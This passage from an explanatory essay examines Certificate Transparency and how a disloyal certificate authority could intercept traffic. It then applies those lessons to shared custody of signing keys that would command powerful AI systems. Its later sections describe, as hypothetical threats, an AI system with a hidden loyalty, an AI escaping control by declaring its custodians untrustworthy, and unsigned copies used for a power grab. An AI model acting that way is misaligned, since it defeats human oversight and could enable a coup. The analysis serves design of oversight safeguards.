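Firefox followed much later. Keeler announced on February 4, 2025, that the desktop version required logging from version 135, though Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) gives version 136. Mozilla extended the requirement to Android with version 145 in late 2025, but a user reported in Mozilla's *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent* that the Android version still loaded a test site without SCTs. Mozilla had not confirmed the report at that point. Treitz found by testing that Microsoft's Edge also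 enforces logging, although Microsoft has no public policy on it.

For years, a certificate had to be logged to be accepted, but CAs had no general duty to log it. DigiCert let customers opt out of logging until June 1, 2026, according to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. Since June 15, 2026, Google has required the CAs in its root store to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate itself. Read literally, this rule might not cover a CA that skips the precertificate. Google's CT policy also still says that issuing a certificate without enough SCTs does not break its root program's rules.

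### A false certificate for a mail provider

An intelligence service that controls a CA trusted by every browser could have it issue a false certificate for a foreign mail provider in order to read a user's mail. The CA could either log the certificate or keep it out of the logs.

If the authority logs the false certificate, it gets signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from honest logs, every browser accepts the certificate, and the service can begin intercepting at once. The logs may take a day to publish the certificate. The provider then has to notice the alert, recognize the certificate as false and persuade browser makers to block it. When Cloudflare reported false certificates to Microsoft in 2025, Microsoft blocked them in about nine hours. Even if the provider reacted instantly, a realistic delay would be a day and nine hours, and the service could copy a whole mailbox in much less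 time.

The CA would face consequences for this afterwards, because the log entry carries its signature. With CT, victims no longer have to supply the kind of evidence that Mozilla asked CNNIC's critics for in 2010. But a log entry doesn't show whether anyone used the certificate, or against whom, so the CA could claim it issued the certificate by mistake during testing. Honest CAs make such mistakes, and a root program might well accept the excuse once.

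When someone discovers a false certificate, the CA is supposed to revoke it so that browsers stop accepting it. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has kept a local list of revoked certificates, which it updates every 12 hours (Mozilla, *CRLite*, 2025). A disloyal CA might refuse to revoke the certificate, and the browser maker would then have to block it.

If the CA does not log the certificate, the certificate has no SCTs, so Chrome, Safari and desktop Firefox refuse the connection and the interception fails. But much other software would accept the certificate. Cloudflare notes that most DNS clients, the programs that look up website addresses, do not require logging. Android apps can opt in to the check from version 16, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, so an app may go without it if its developer does nothing. If the target reads mail in an app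 like this, the service could intercept it without leaving an entry in any log.

Some browsers would also accept the certificate. Chrome stops enforcing CT if it has received neither security updates nor a new list of logs for 70 days. Google does this so that old copies of Chrome don't reject SCTs from new logs. Administrators can also exempt their organization's domains. Firefox doesn't require SCTs for certificates issued under a root the user installed, so CT would not have stopped the interception in Kazakhstan.

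### When log operators help the CA

A CA could also recruit two log operators to issue signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for the false certificate without publishing it. Browsers would accept the certificate, but monitors would never see it. Or a dishonest log operator could show monitors one version of the log and everyone else another.

Treitz analyzed these attacks in a formal model of CT, using software to search for ways to cheat undetected. Browsers recognize logs from seven or eight operators, and an attacker who knows the target's browser can choose which two to use. CT therefore fails if any two operators collude with the CA. Seven operators form 21 pairs, and eight form 28. A CA that runs a recognized log itself, as Sectigo does, would need only one other operator. The model does not show that any operator has cheated.

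Chrome used to require that one of the SCTs come from a Google log, so nobody could carry out this attack on Chrome users without a Google log taking part. Chrome 100 dropped that rule in 2022. Hardenize welcomed the change in *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy*, because a failure of Google's logs would no longer disrupt the whole system. The change also made collusion easier.

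Google has two ways to detect a log that breaks the rules. The first is a monitor that tests whether logs publish certificates on time and keep their records consistent. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, says engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. The monitor cannot look for a certificate it has no record of. The second is SCT auditing, in which Chrome users who have opted in send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain them.

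Auditing is much more likely to expose mass interception than targeted interception. If Chrome audits each certificate with probability *p*, and the attacker presents the false certificate *n* times to users who have opted in, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure. An attacker who presents the certificate 30,000 times has a 95 percent chance of being caught. One who presents it 20 times to a single dissident has a 0.2 percent chance, or none if the dissident has not opted in.

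Treitz found that auditing can identify both the dishonest CA and the dishonest log for every certificate it covers, but only if the monitor is honest. Google runs the only monitor that receives the audit reports. Currently, outsiders could not tell whether it had ignored a false certificate or never received it. Treitz sketched a remedy in which the monitor gives the browser a signed receipt, but nobody has developed this into a practical proposal. Keeler said that Mozilla should probably look into auditing that protects users' privacy, and called it future work.

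Google also has a large say in which logs browsers trust. Ben Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025) explains that Mozilla recognizes the logs on Google's list and refers operators who want to join it to Google. Treitz concludes that Google essentially makes this decision even for other browsers. This matters less than control over a CA, since a log cannot create a certificate for a website by itself. But CT spreads trust across only a small group of companies, and Google has approved most of their logs for everybody.

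### Published but unnoticed

A false certificate can remain in properly run logs for a long time before anyone objects. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Someone with one of these certificates, its private key and control over part of the network could have impersonated the service to software that trusted Fina.

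Cloudflare runs CT logs and sells a monitoring service, so it is better placed than almost anyone to notice such certificates. It still learned about them from outsiders in September 2025, and its staff misfiled the first two reports. Its system had not sent alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some of its domains because it had not filtered them well enough to handle the number of certificates it deals with.

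Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates. Many were revoked within minutes, but one remained valid from May 24 to September 4, 2025. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most DNS clients would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

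Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. The security blog Unmitigated Risk pointed out that this exposed people who used Edge or other programs that rely on Windows' root store. So whether a disloyal CA can harm someone still depends a good deal on which root store their software uses.

Smaller websites are likely to watch the logs even less closely. Cloudflare's alerts are off by default, according to *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, its instructions for the service. One customer quoted in Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* turned them off for all their sites after getting too many about ordinary renewals. Cloudflare no longer sends alerts about certificates it issues for its customers, which should make an unexpected one easier to spot. But monitors cannot be sure they have fetched every certificate,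 according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems.

The logs also differ in which CAs they accept. A log accepts only certificates that lead back to a root on its own list, which keeps people from filling it with junk. In October 2019, Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that one DigiCert log accepted only 16 percent of the roots in Microsoft's store, while Google's main logs accepted 97 percent. Only one log accepted every root that Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla trusted, and Chrome did not recognize that log.

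The differences remained in 2025. When Mozilla updated its policy for logs that October, the log operator Pim van Pelt wrote that his two sets of logs might not accept the same roots, because the software behind one of them needed a disruptive restart to update its list. Ryan Dickson replied for Chrome that logs must keep adding new roots as Chrome accepts them. Mozilla decided to expect updates "within a reasonable time" and to allow exceptions if operators explain them.

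These gaps do not help a forger get Chrome to accept a certificate, because a certificate that no log accepts has no SCTs. They mainly reduce the number of logs available to some CAs. They can also stop an outsider who finds an unlogged certificate from submitting it to a log as evidence, most likely when it comes from an obscure CA that few root stores include.

### Limits on what a CA can sign

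Unlike CT, which exposes false certificates, a name constraint prevents a CA from issuing usable certificates for domains outside a set list. The list is a field in the CA's own certificate, and browsers that honor it reject the CA's certificates for any other domain. If CNNIC had put such a list in MCS's certificate instead of relying on a contract, these browsers would have rejected the firewall's certificates for Google's sites.

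A constraint doesn't protect websites inside the permitted domains. A CA confined to .ae could not intercept an Emirati activist's Gmail, but it could impersonate any .ae site she visits. Constraints are also unpopular with CAs whose customers use .com addresses, and DarkMatter and BJCA both objected for this reason. If Mozilla writes a limit into Firefox's code instead of the certificate, the limit may not apply in programs that copy Mozilla's root list.

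Key pinning protected Google's sites from the MCS certificates in Chrome, which has a built-in record of the keys to expect from those sites. Pinning works against unauthorized certificates from any CA, but the browser maker has to add each site to the record, which isn't practical for the whole web.

A general version, HTTP Public Key Pinning, let any website tell visiting browsers which keys to remember. It did not protect a user's first visit, and it put websites at risk. An owner who lost the pinned keys could lock out returning visitors for weeks or months, and an intruder who briefly controlled a site could set their own pins and demand a ransom. Few sites adopted it, and by 2020 Chrome and Firefox had dropped it. Most sites now depend on CT, which makes a false certificate public but does not block it.

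### Cutoff dates and shorter lifetimes

When a root program distrusts a CA, it can set a cutoff date so that websites with existing certificates keep working. Mozilla's cutoffs for CNNIC and TrustCor relied on the start date in each certificate, which a dishonest CA can backdate. Google now normally uses the timestamps that logs provide in SCTs (a setting called SCTNotAfter), so a CA would also need a log to backdate its timestamp. This protection works only in software that checks SCTs, and false certificates issued before the cutoff remain usable until they expire or somebody blocks them.

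Shorter lifetimes reduce that remaining risk. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum approved a schedule of maximum lifetimes for website certificates, which Unmitigated Risk sets out:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

Joe DeBlasio confirmed in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* that the 200-day limit on certificate lifetimes is now in force. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were each valid for a year. From 2029, a certificate obtained just before a cutoff will expire within seven weeks.

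Short certificate lifetimes help most against an attacker who has broken into a CA and then lost access. A disloyal CA can issue another false certificate when the last one expires, although each new one it logs gives others another chance to notice. Short lifetimes also do not prevent a quick operation. The DigiNotar attacker used the false Google certificate for only a few weeks, so even a 47-day limit would have made little difference to the victims.

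Mozilla offered to let an established CA hold DarkMatter's and TrustCor's keys. This arrangement is the strongest of these limits because it takes away their power to sign certificates, but users still have to rely on the loyalty of the CA that holds the keys.

### Who still depends on a CA's loyalty?

A CA operator's loyalty matters less than it did in 2015, at least for people who use a current browser to visit sites whose owners monitor the Certificate Transparency (CT) logs. A CA that wants to deceive them has to risk public exposure or find log operators willing to help. That strongly deters a CA that wants to stay in business, but only weakly deters an owner who would sacrifice the CA to read one important mailbox, since CT usually reveals the certificate only after the interception has begun.

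A CA's loyalty matters most to people whose software accepts unlogged certificates, because a disloyal CA can deceive them without leaving a public trace. It also matters a great deal to dissidents and journalists, who are the most likely targets of an operation too small for random auditing to catch and who may use small local services that nobody monitors.

Firefox did not check whether certificates had been logged when Mozilla judged CNNIC, DarkMatter and TrustCor, so its users had less protection against a disloyal CA than they have now. Mozilla could be somewhat more lenient today if it had only desktop Firefox to consider. But Linux distributions and server software also copy its root list, and copying the list does not make them check for logging.

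## Who should hold the keys that authorize commands to an AI system?

If a powerful AI system obeyed only instructions with a valid digital signature, whoever held the signing key could command it. No single company or official should hold that key alone. Requiring several custodians to sign together is much safer, but only if they are independent of one another. The certificate cases show how hard that independence is to verify. By late 2026, companies had published protocols in which people sign instructions for AI systems that shop and pay on their behalf. A key that commands an entire powerful system is an extrapolation from these protocols.

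### From signed payments to a command key

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for somebody, such as booking a flight. The airline's website needs to know whom the agent works for and what it may do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose that the user create a digital authorization, which the agent presents to the website. The website should then be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. They compare this to letting a calendar app read one's appointments, but think agents need more care because they are more capable and act on their own.

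Payment companies have gone furthest with this idea. According to the survey in *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol for agent payments turns the user's consent into a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants. Lan and colleagues proposed an addition to Google's protocol that makes each mandate work only once.

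*Provable Authority* proposes a protocol for organizations. Before an agent's action takes effect, the system looks up the agent's authority in the same record that governs human staff. If the authority is still current and the action is within the agent's limits, the system issues a single-use credential.

These designs keep an agent within the authority somebody has given it, but they don't settle who should have that authority in the first place. In the organizational protocol, anyone who can edit the authority record can give an agent more power. The holder of a command key would have similar power over an entire AI system.

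The software that checks commands would need protection as well as the key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that credentials support a decision about what an agent may do, while the services it uses have to enforce the limits. A clever message might persuade an AI model to accept an unsigned order, so an ordinary program would have to check each signature and pass on only the valid commands. That program would store the public half of the command key as its trust anchor, much as a browser stores root certificates. Anyone who could alter the program or replace the stored key could command the system without the custodians, so choosing them carefully would achieve little if one engineer could change the software.

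### Why one person should not hold it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Their report, which Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarizes, is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think the most likely plotters, even in established democracies, are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These are also the people who would most naturally expect to hold a command key.

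*AI-enabled coups*, the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even dictators currently rely on other people to stay in power. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and some of them may refuse an unlawful order. If AI systems did this work and obeyed whoever held a single key, that person would need nobody else's cooperation. Splitting the key among several custodians restores some chance of refusal, but it is a weak substitute because a coup that once needed thousands of people to obey might need only three custodians to agree.

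Custodians also help with only one of the report's three risks, that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, because those leaders would need the custodians' signatures to use it. But an AI system might have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and could obey its real master without any signature. A few people might also have exclusive access to dangerous capabilities through a copy of the system that doesn't check signatures.

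### How far the comparison with certificate authorities goes

Because nearly every CA can sign for any website, a single disloyal one is enough for an attack. Even with only five CAs, each with a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance of at least one disloyal CA would be about 23 percent. An AI system might have a single custodian, which would avoid the risk of depending on the least trustworthy of many, but that custodian would be very hard to replace. TrustCor's customers could buy certificates from another CA, but if an AI system's only custodian lost its position, nobody could give lawful commands. Root programs usually weigh a CA's benefit against its risk, and that test would nearly always favor keeping a suspect custodian. A successor therefore has to be ready before the custodian needs to be replaced.

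A bigger difference from web certificates is that some lawful commands to an AI system have to stay secret for a while, such as orders to a system that defends a country's networks. Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject certificates without proof of logging and because a website's owner can recognize a certificate it never ordered. An AI system could similarly refuse any command that did not appear in a log. For secret commands, the log could publish a short digest of each one, which would later prove that nobody had changed it. Outsiders could not judge from a digest whether the command was lawful. Inspectors with access to the full text could, but the public would then depend on the inspectors' loyalty as well.

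Even if a log of commands to an AI system were fully readable, no one would be in the position of a website's owner, who knows which certificates were authorized for the site. A person harmed by a command may not know who was entitled to give it.

The comparison between certificate authorities and custodians of command keys is weakest when a custodian has to be removed. Mozilla could stop trusting the certificate authority CNNIC because CNNIC had no control over Firefox. But an AI system may itself check the signatures on the commands it receives. If it can decide which custodians to obey, it can escape control by declaring them untrustworthy. If it must obey every properly signed command, a disloyal custodian can order it to ignore his removal. Neither the AI system nor the current custodians should therefore be able to change the list of accepted custodians on their own.

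The system's developer is an obvious candidate to keep that list, but its leaders are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about. A government could keep it instead, but that raises the same worry. The four large root programs at least decide separately, and a user who disagrees with one can switch browsers, but nobody outside a government can switch to a different version of that government's AI system.

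Removing a custodian also has to end the authority he passed on to others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a proposal called VERA, which treats delegation as a network of who has authorized whom. When someone withdraws an authorization, an agent shared by several parties keeps working as long as another independent chain of authorization reaches it, so one removal doesn't stop everyone's work. But two chains that look independent in the network may lead back to the same owner.

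An AI system could carry out a harmful command within seconds, and the harm might be impossible to undo. A false certificate can also do lasting harm, but the attacker needs a position on the network to use it, and browser makers can block it once they know about it. Discovering abuse afterwards helps much less with commands, so the limits have to apply beforehand. One proposal in the review, Bounded Agents, keeps a record of what an agent has already done and a budget for what it may still do, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A command key could have similar limits, plus a waiting period or extra signatures for anything irreversible.

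Waiting for signatures is risky when a country is under attack and defenders need to act at once. A command to stop could reasonably require fewer signatures than a command to act, although plotters might want to switch off an AI system that protects the government from them.

Several lessons from the certificate cases still apply despite these differences. Technical limits protect better than contracts, as CNNIC's experience with MCS showed. The equivalent for AI agents is a credential that cryptographically prevents its holder from passing on more authority than it received. A company with worrying ties could also get an offer like the one Mozilla made to DarkMatter. It could propose commands and deal with users, but somebody else would hold the key. TrustCor passed its yearly audits while sharing officers with a spyware maker, so clean audits are weak evidence of a custodian's loyalty.

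### What three of five signatures achieve

Suppose that five custodians each hold a share of the command key and any three of them can sign. Suppose also that each custodian has a 5 percent chance of secretly serving the same adversary, independently of the others. The 5 percent is invented. The adversary can command the system if he controls at least three custodians, and there are three ways this can happen:

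- He controls exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113 percent.
- He controls exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003 percent.
- He controls all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003 percent.

The 10 in the first line is the number of ways to pick three custodians out of five. The total is about 0.12 percent, or 1 in 860. A single custodian would carry a risk of 5 percent, so sharing the key makes capture about 43 times less likely.

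If three of the five custodians secretly belong to one owner, an adversary with a 5 percent chance of controlling that owner has a 5 percent chance of getting three signatures at once. The other two custodians can't authorize a command on their own, so the total risk is 5 percent, the same as with a single custodian. An auditor could confirm that three separate companies had signed every command and still miss the shared ownership. Even if only two custodians share an owner, the risk is about 0.73 percent, six times what it would be if all five were independent.

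Custodians can fail together even without a common owner. They might all live in one country, whose government could compel them, or use signing devices from one manufacturer. If there is a 2 percent chance that a government secretly compels all five custodians, the chance that they fail together is at least 2 percent, however honest they are.

Requiring more signatures lowers the risk of capture but makes it easier to block a lawful command. With five custodians and three required signatures, three refusals block a command because only two signers remain. The adversary who controls the hidden owner can therefore also veto any command, including an order to stop. The table compares three rules. Its last column assumes that each custodian independently has a 5 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a lawful command.

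| Signatures required | Capture risk, all five independent | Capture risk, three with one hidden owner | Refusals that block a command | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 0.49% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 1 | 23% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three gives about ten times better protection against a hidden owner who controls three custodians. However, about one lawful command in 44 would fail, which might be acceptable for irreversible commands but would be dangerous in an emergency. Whatever the threshold, it is still necessary to find out who the custodians are.

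### The custodians of the internet's root key

The internet has relied on shared custody of an important key since 2010. DNSSEC adds signatures to answers from the DNS directory so that software can recognize forgeries. The signatures form a chain leading to a single key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA function and keeps it in protected hardware at an eastern and a western site.

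Outside volunteers take part in every use of the key. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, 14 cryptographic officers help to activate the hardware, seven of them for each site. Another seven people, the recovery key share holders, keep smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the key after a catastrophe. An ordinary signing ceremony works roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, the American company Verisign prepares a file with the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter and sends it to IANA, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
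2. The officers travel to the site. Each brings the key to a safe deposit box there, which contains a credential for operating the hardware (IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*).
3. Credentials from three of the site's seven officers activate the root key. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* takes this number from the official practice statement and adds that other people control access to the safes and the hardware. Three dishonest officers therefore couldn't sign anything by themselves.
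4. The hardware signs the file while the officers, staff from ICANN and Verisign, and outside auditors watch. The officers then tell the wider internet community whether the ceremony was conducted properly.

The procedure usually takes three to four hours. According to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case some have travel problems.

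Recovering the backup takes five of the seven share holders. Routine signing can continue even if four officers at a site are missing, but three missing share holders would prevent a recovery. The stricter requirement for recovery is sensible because a stolen backup would be very dangerous and IANA should almost never need to use it. Custodians of a command key could likewise set higher thresholds for whatever would do the most harm if misused.

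Volunteers apply by submitting a statement of interest. IANA looks for integrity, sound judgment, knowledge of the DNS and a diverse group, and the candidates it picks must pass a background check. Nobody from ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the ICANN affiliate that does IANA's work, may serve. These organizations prepare and publish the data at the top of the DNS, so the rule separates those who request signatures from those who help to release them. The volunteers are unpaid, though IANA can cover their travel and give them a stipend.

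IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, with only one under the United States. The recovery share holders include one from China and two from the United States. No three officers at one site live in the same country, so no government could compel three of them on the basis of residence alone.

IANA can dismiss an officer who does not attend at least one ceremony a year. Officers become eligible for mandatory retirement after five years, but IANA retires at most one per ceremony to avoid losing experience all at once. Three current officers have served since 2015 or earlier, so IANA has not applied the limit strictly. Recovery share holders have no term limit, and three have held their cards since 2010.

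IANA's system is a good model for dividing custody of the keys but a weaker one for vetting the custodians. IANA picks the volunteers who are supposed to watch over its work, and it keeps the candidates' identities confidential until it has chosen. Its published criteria exclude three organizations by name, but they don't mention ties to governments or intelligence services or prohibit two officers from having the same employer. The background check may cover some of this, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

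The officers also have an easier job than the custodians of a command key would. They approve a file that someone prepared weeks earlier, that looks much the same every quarter, and that anyone may eventually inspect. They have to notice if something irregular happens. The custodian of a command key might have an hour to decide whether an unfamiliar, secret order is lawful, and would need legal advice, enough information about the situation, and protection from punishment for refusing. DNSSEC has not had to provide any of these.

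### Independence tests in AI audit laws

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit AI companies. Auditors inspect AI systems rather than command them, but an auditor and a key custodian both have to resist pressure from a powerful client.

In Illinois, a large AI developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers developers of the most heavily trained models if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. For the auditor to count as independent, neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier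 AI* (2026). The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires auditors who check whether an AI company's controls comply with state law to register with the state from 2029. An auditor may not audit its own work, and must decline a job if any financial, business, employment "or other interest or relationship" would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. People working on the audit may not negotiate for a job with the company while the audit is under way, and anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at that company in the previous 12 months may not take part.

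Another new California law, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate expert organizations that assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organization is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and that company's affiliates. The software industry group BSA complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for these organizations. The final law still leaves most details to the agency.

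These tests would work reasonably well against an obvious conflict, such as a custodian who owns shares in the company that wants a command signed, but less well against a hidden common owner. Under the Illinois test as Latham & Watkins describe it, two sister companies might pass because neither has a financial interest in the other, even though one person owns both. DigitalTrust and DarkMatter were in this position. SB 813 comes closer to covering this case because it refers to affiliates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* usefully defines affiliates to include anyone under common control with a company, directly or through intermediaries. A rule for custodians could combine California's test with the Illinois definition.

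All three laws mainly deal with independence from the company under review. A custodian also has to be independent of outsiders, such as an intelligence service, and of the other custodians. AB 1405's phrase about other relationships might cover an outsider. But an auditor registering in California only has to supply its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, its certifications, a description of its services and its procedures. It does not have to name its owners, so the state would have to learn of a troubling owner some other way, as Mozilla did with TrustCor.

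The laws also show that finding enough candidates may be hard. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool considerably at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. A command key with five custodians would need five qualified candidates who are independent of each other.

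### Rules for choosing custodians

Every company that holds a share of the key should disclose who ultimately owns it. New York already asks this of large AI developers. From January 2027, a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The five-year period is useful because TrustCor's defense relied partly on ties that it said had ended the year before. The TrustCor case also suggests that custodians should list their directors and officers.

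Disclosure of ownership helps even though a dishonest owner may lie or hide behind a friend's name, because a specific false statement gives outsiders something to disprove and gives the reviewers a reason for removal that does not require proof of spying. Under New York's law, however, five allies with 4.9 percent each would stay below the disclosure limit while together owning almost a quarter of the company. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the law requires disclosure only of owners with 50 percent or more. The fine for not filing or correcting a false statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the smallest covered developer's revenue.

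Publishing the custodians' identities lets an adversary learn whom to bribe or threaten. IANA accepts this risk and publishes its volunteers' names and countries. For a command key, the names of the companies and their owners should be public too, because outsiders uncovered TrustCor's ties. The public does not need to know which employees hold the key shares or where they keep them.

People and organizations that would profit from misusing a command key should not hold a share of it. This would exclude a spyware maker, or a company that would gain from sabotaging the AI system's owner. The rule removes the need to guess a candidate's intentions. But a command key to a very capable system could be valuable to almost anyone, so a strict version of the rule would exclude every government, AI company and defense contractor, and could leave only people who don't understand the commands.

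A narrower rule modeled on DNSSEC would be more practical. Under it, whoever requests a command could not also approve it, and no interest group could hold enough shares to sign alone. A government could hold one of five shares and request lawful commands, but the three required signatures would all have to come from custodians it does not control. It also could not block anyone else's command by itself.

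Custodians should have to answer questions about their ownership, funding and clients within a fixed time. TrustCor could not clearly explain its own history, and this did more to end Mozilla's trust than any proof of misuse. SB 813 offers a partial model. The organizations it covers must report each year any changes in their governance policies and funding that bear on their independence, and the agency must consider any material misrepresentation when deciding whether to suspend them.

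A hostile government or a competitor could abuse this duty by making more accusations than a custodian can answer, and an intelligence service could train a custodian to answer convincingly. The reviewers should therefore choose the questions and limit them to facts that an honest custodian can document. A good answer should end the inquiry only if somebody has checked the documents.

When a company that holds a share of the key changes ownership, its share should stop working and start again only after a review. New York requires a new disclosure statement whenever ownership of an AI model is transferred. The purchase of a key custodian needs at least as much attention, even if its staff and equipment stay the same. An individual custodian's share should also stop working until a review when that person changes employers or moves to another country.

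A secret sale would not trigger the review. Frequent reviews would also give the reviewers power over the custodians, because the reviewers could suspend a custodian shortly before an important vote. Suspending one of the five custodians is tolerable if any three of the other four can still sign. If two are suspended, all three remaining custodians must sign, so any one of them could block every command. The rules should therefore require replacements to be appointed before a second custodian is suspended.

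The rules should say in advance who can remove a custodian, on what evidence, and who takes over. Otherwise people will argue over these questions during a crisis, when those who want a command signed have a strong reason to replace any custodian who refuses. Under AB 1405, for example, California must give an auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem before removing the auditor from the register.

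Giving notice and a hearing before removal is fair to auditors but dangerous for a command key. A disloyal custodian who receives notice has time to use his share, or to help others use theirs, before he loses it. The reviewers should be able to suspend the share immediately on reasonable suspicion. People who did not order the suspension should then hear the custodian's case by a fixed deadline. An honest custodian who was wrongly suspected would lose signing power for a few weeks, which is much less harmful than one irreversible command.

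A fixed removal procedure can also protect a bad custodian if its list of grounds is too narrow. Mozilla avoids this by reserving the right to remove a CA for any reason. A browser maker can safely have that freedom because it does not command anybody through the CAs it removes. But people with the same freedom to remove an AI system's custodians could replace them with allies and then take control of the system. They should therefore have broad power to suspend one custodian but very little power to choose the successor. A reserve list, like the one IANA keeps for its volunteers, would help if somebody other than the people who order suspensions chose its members and their order in advance.
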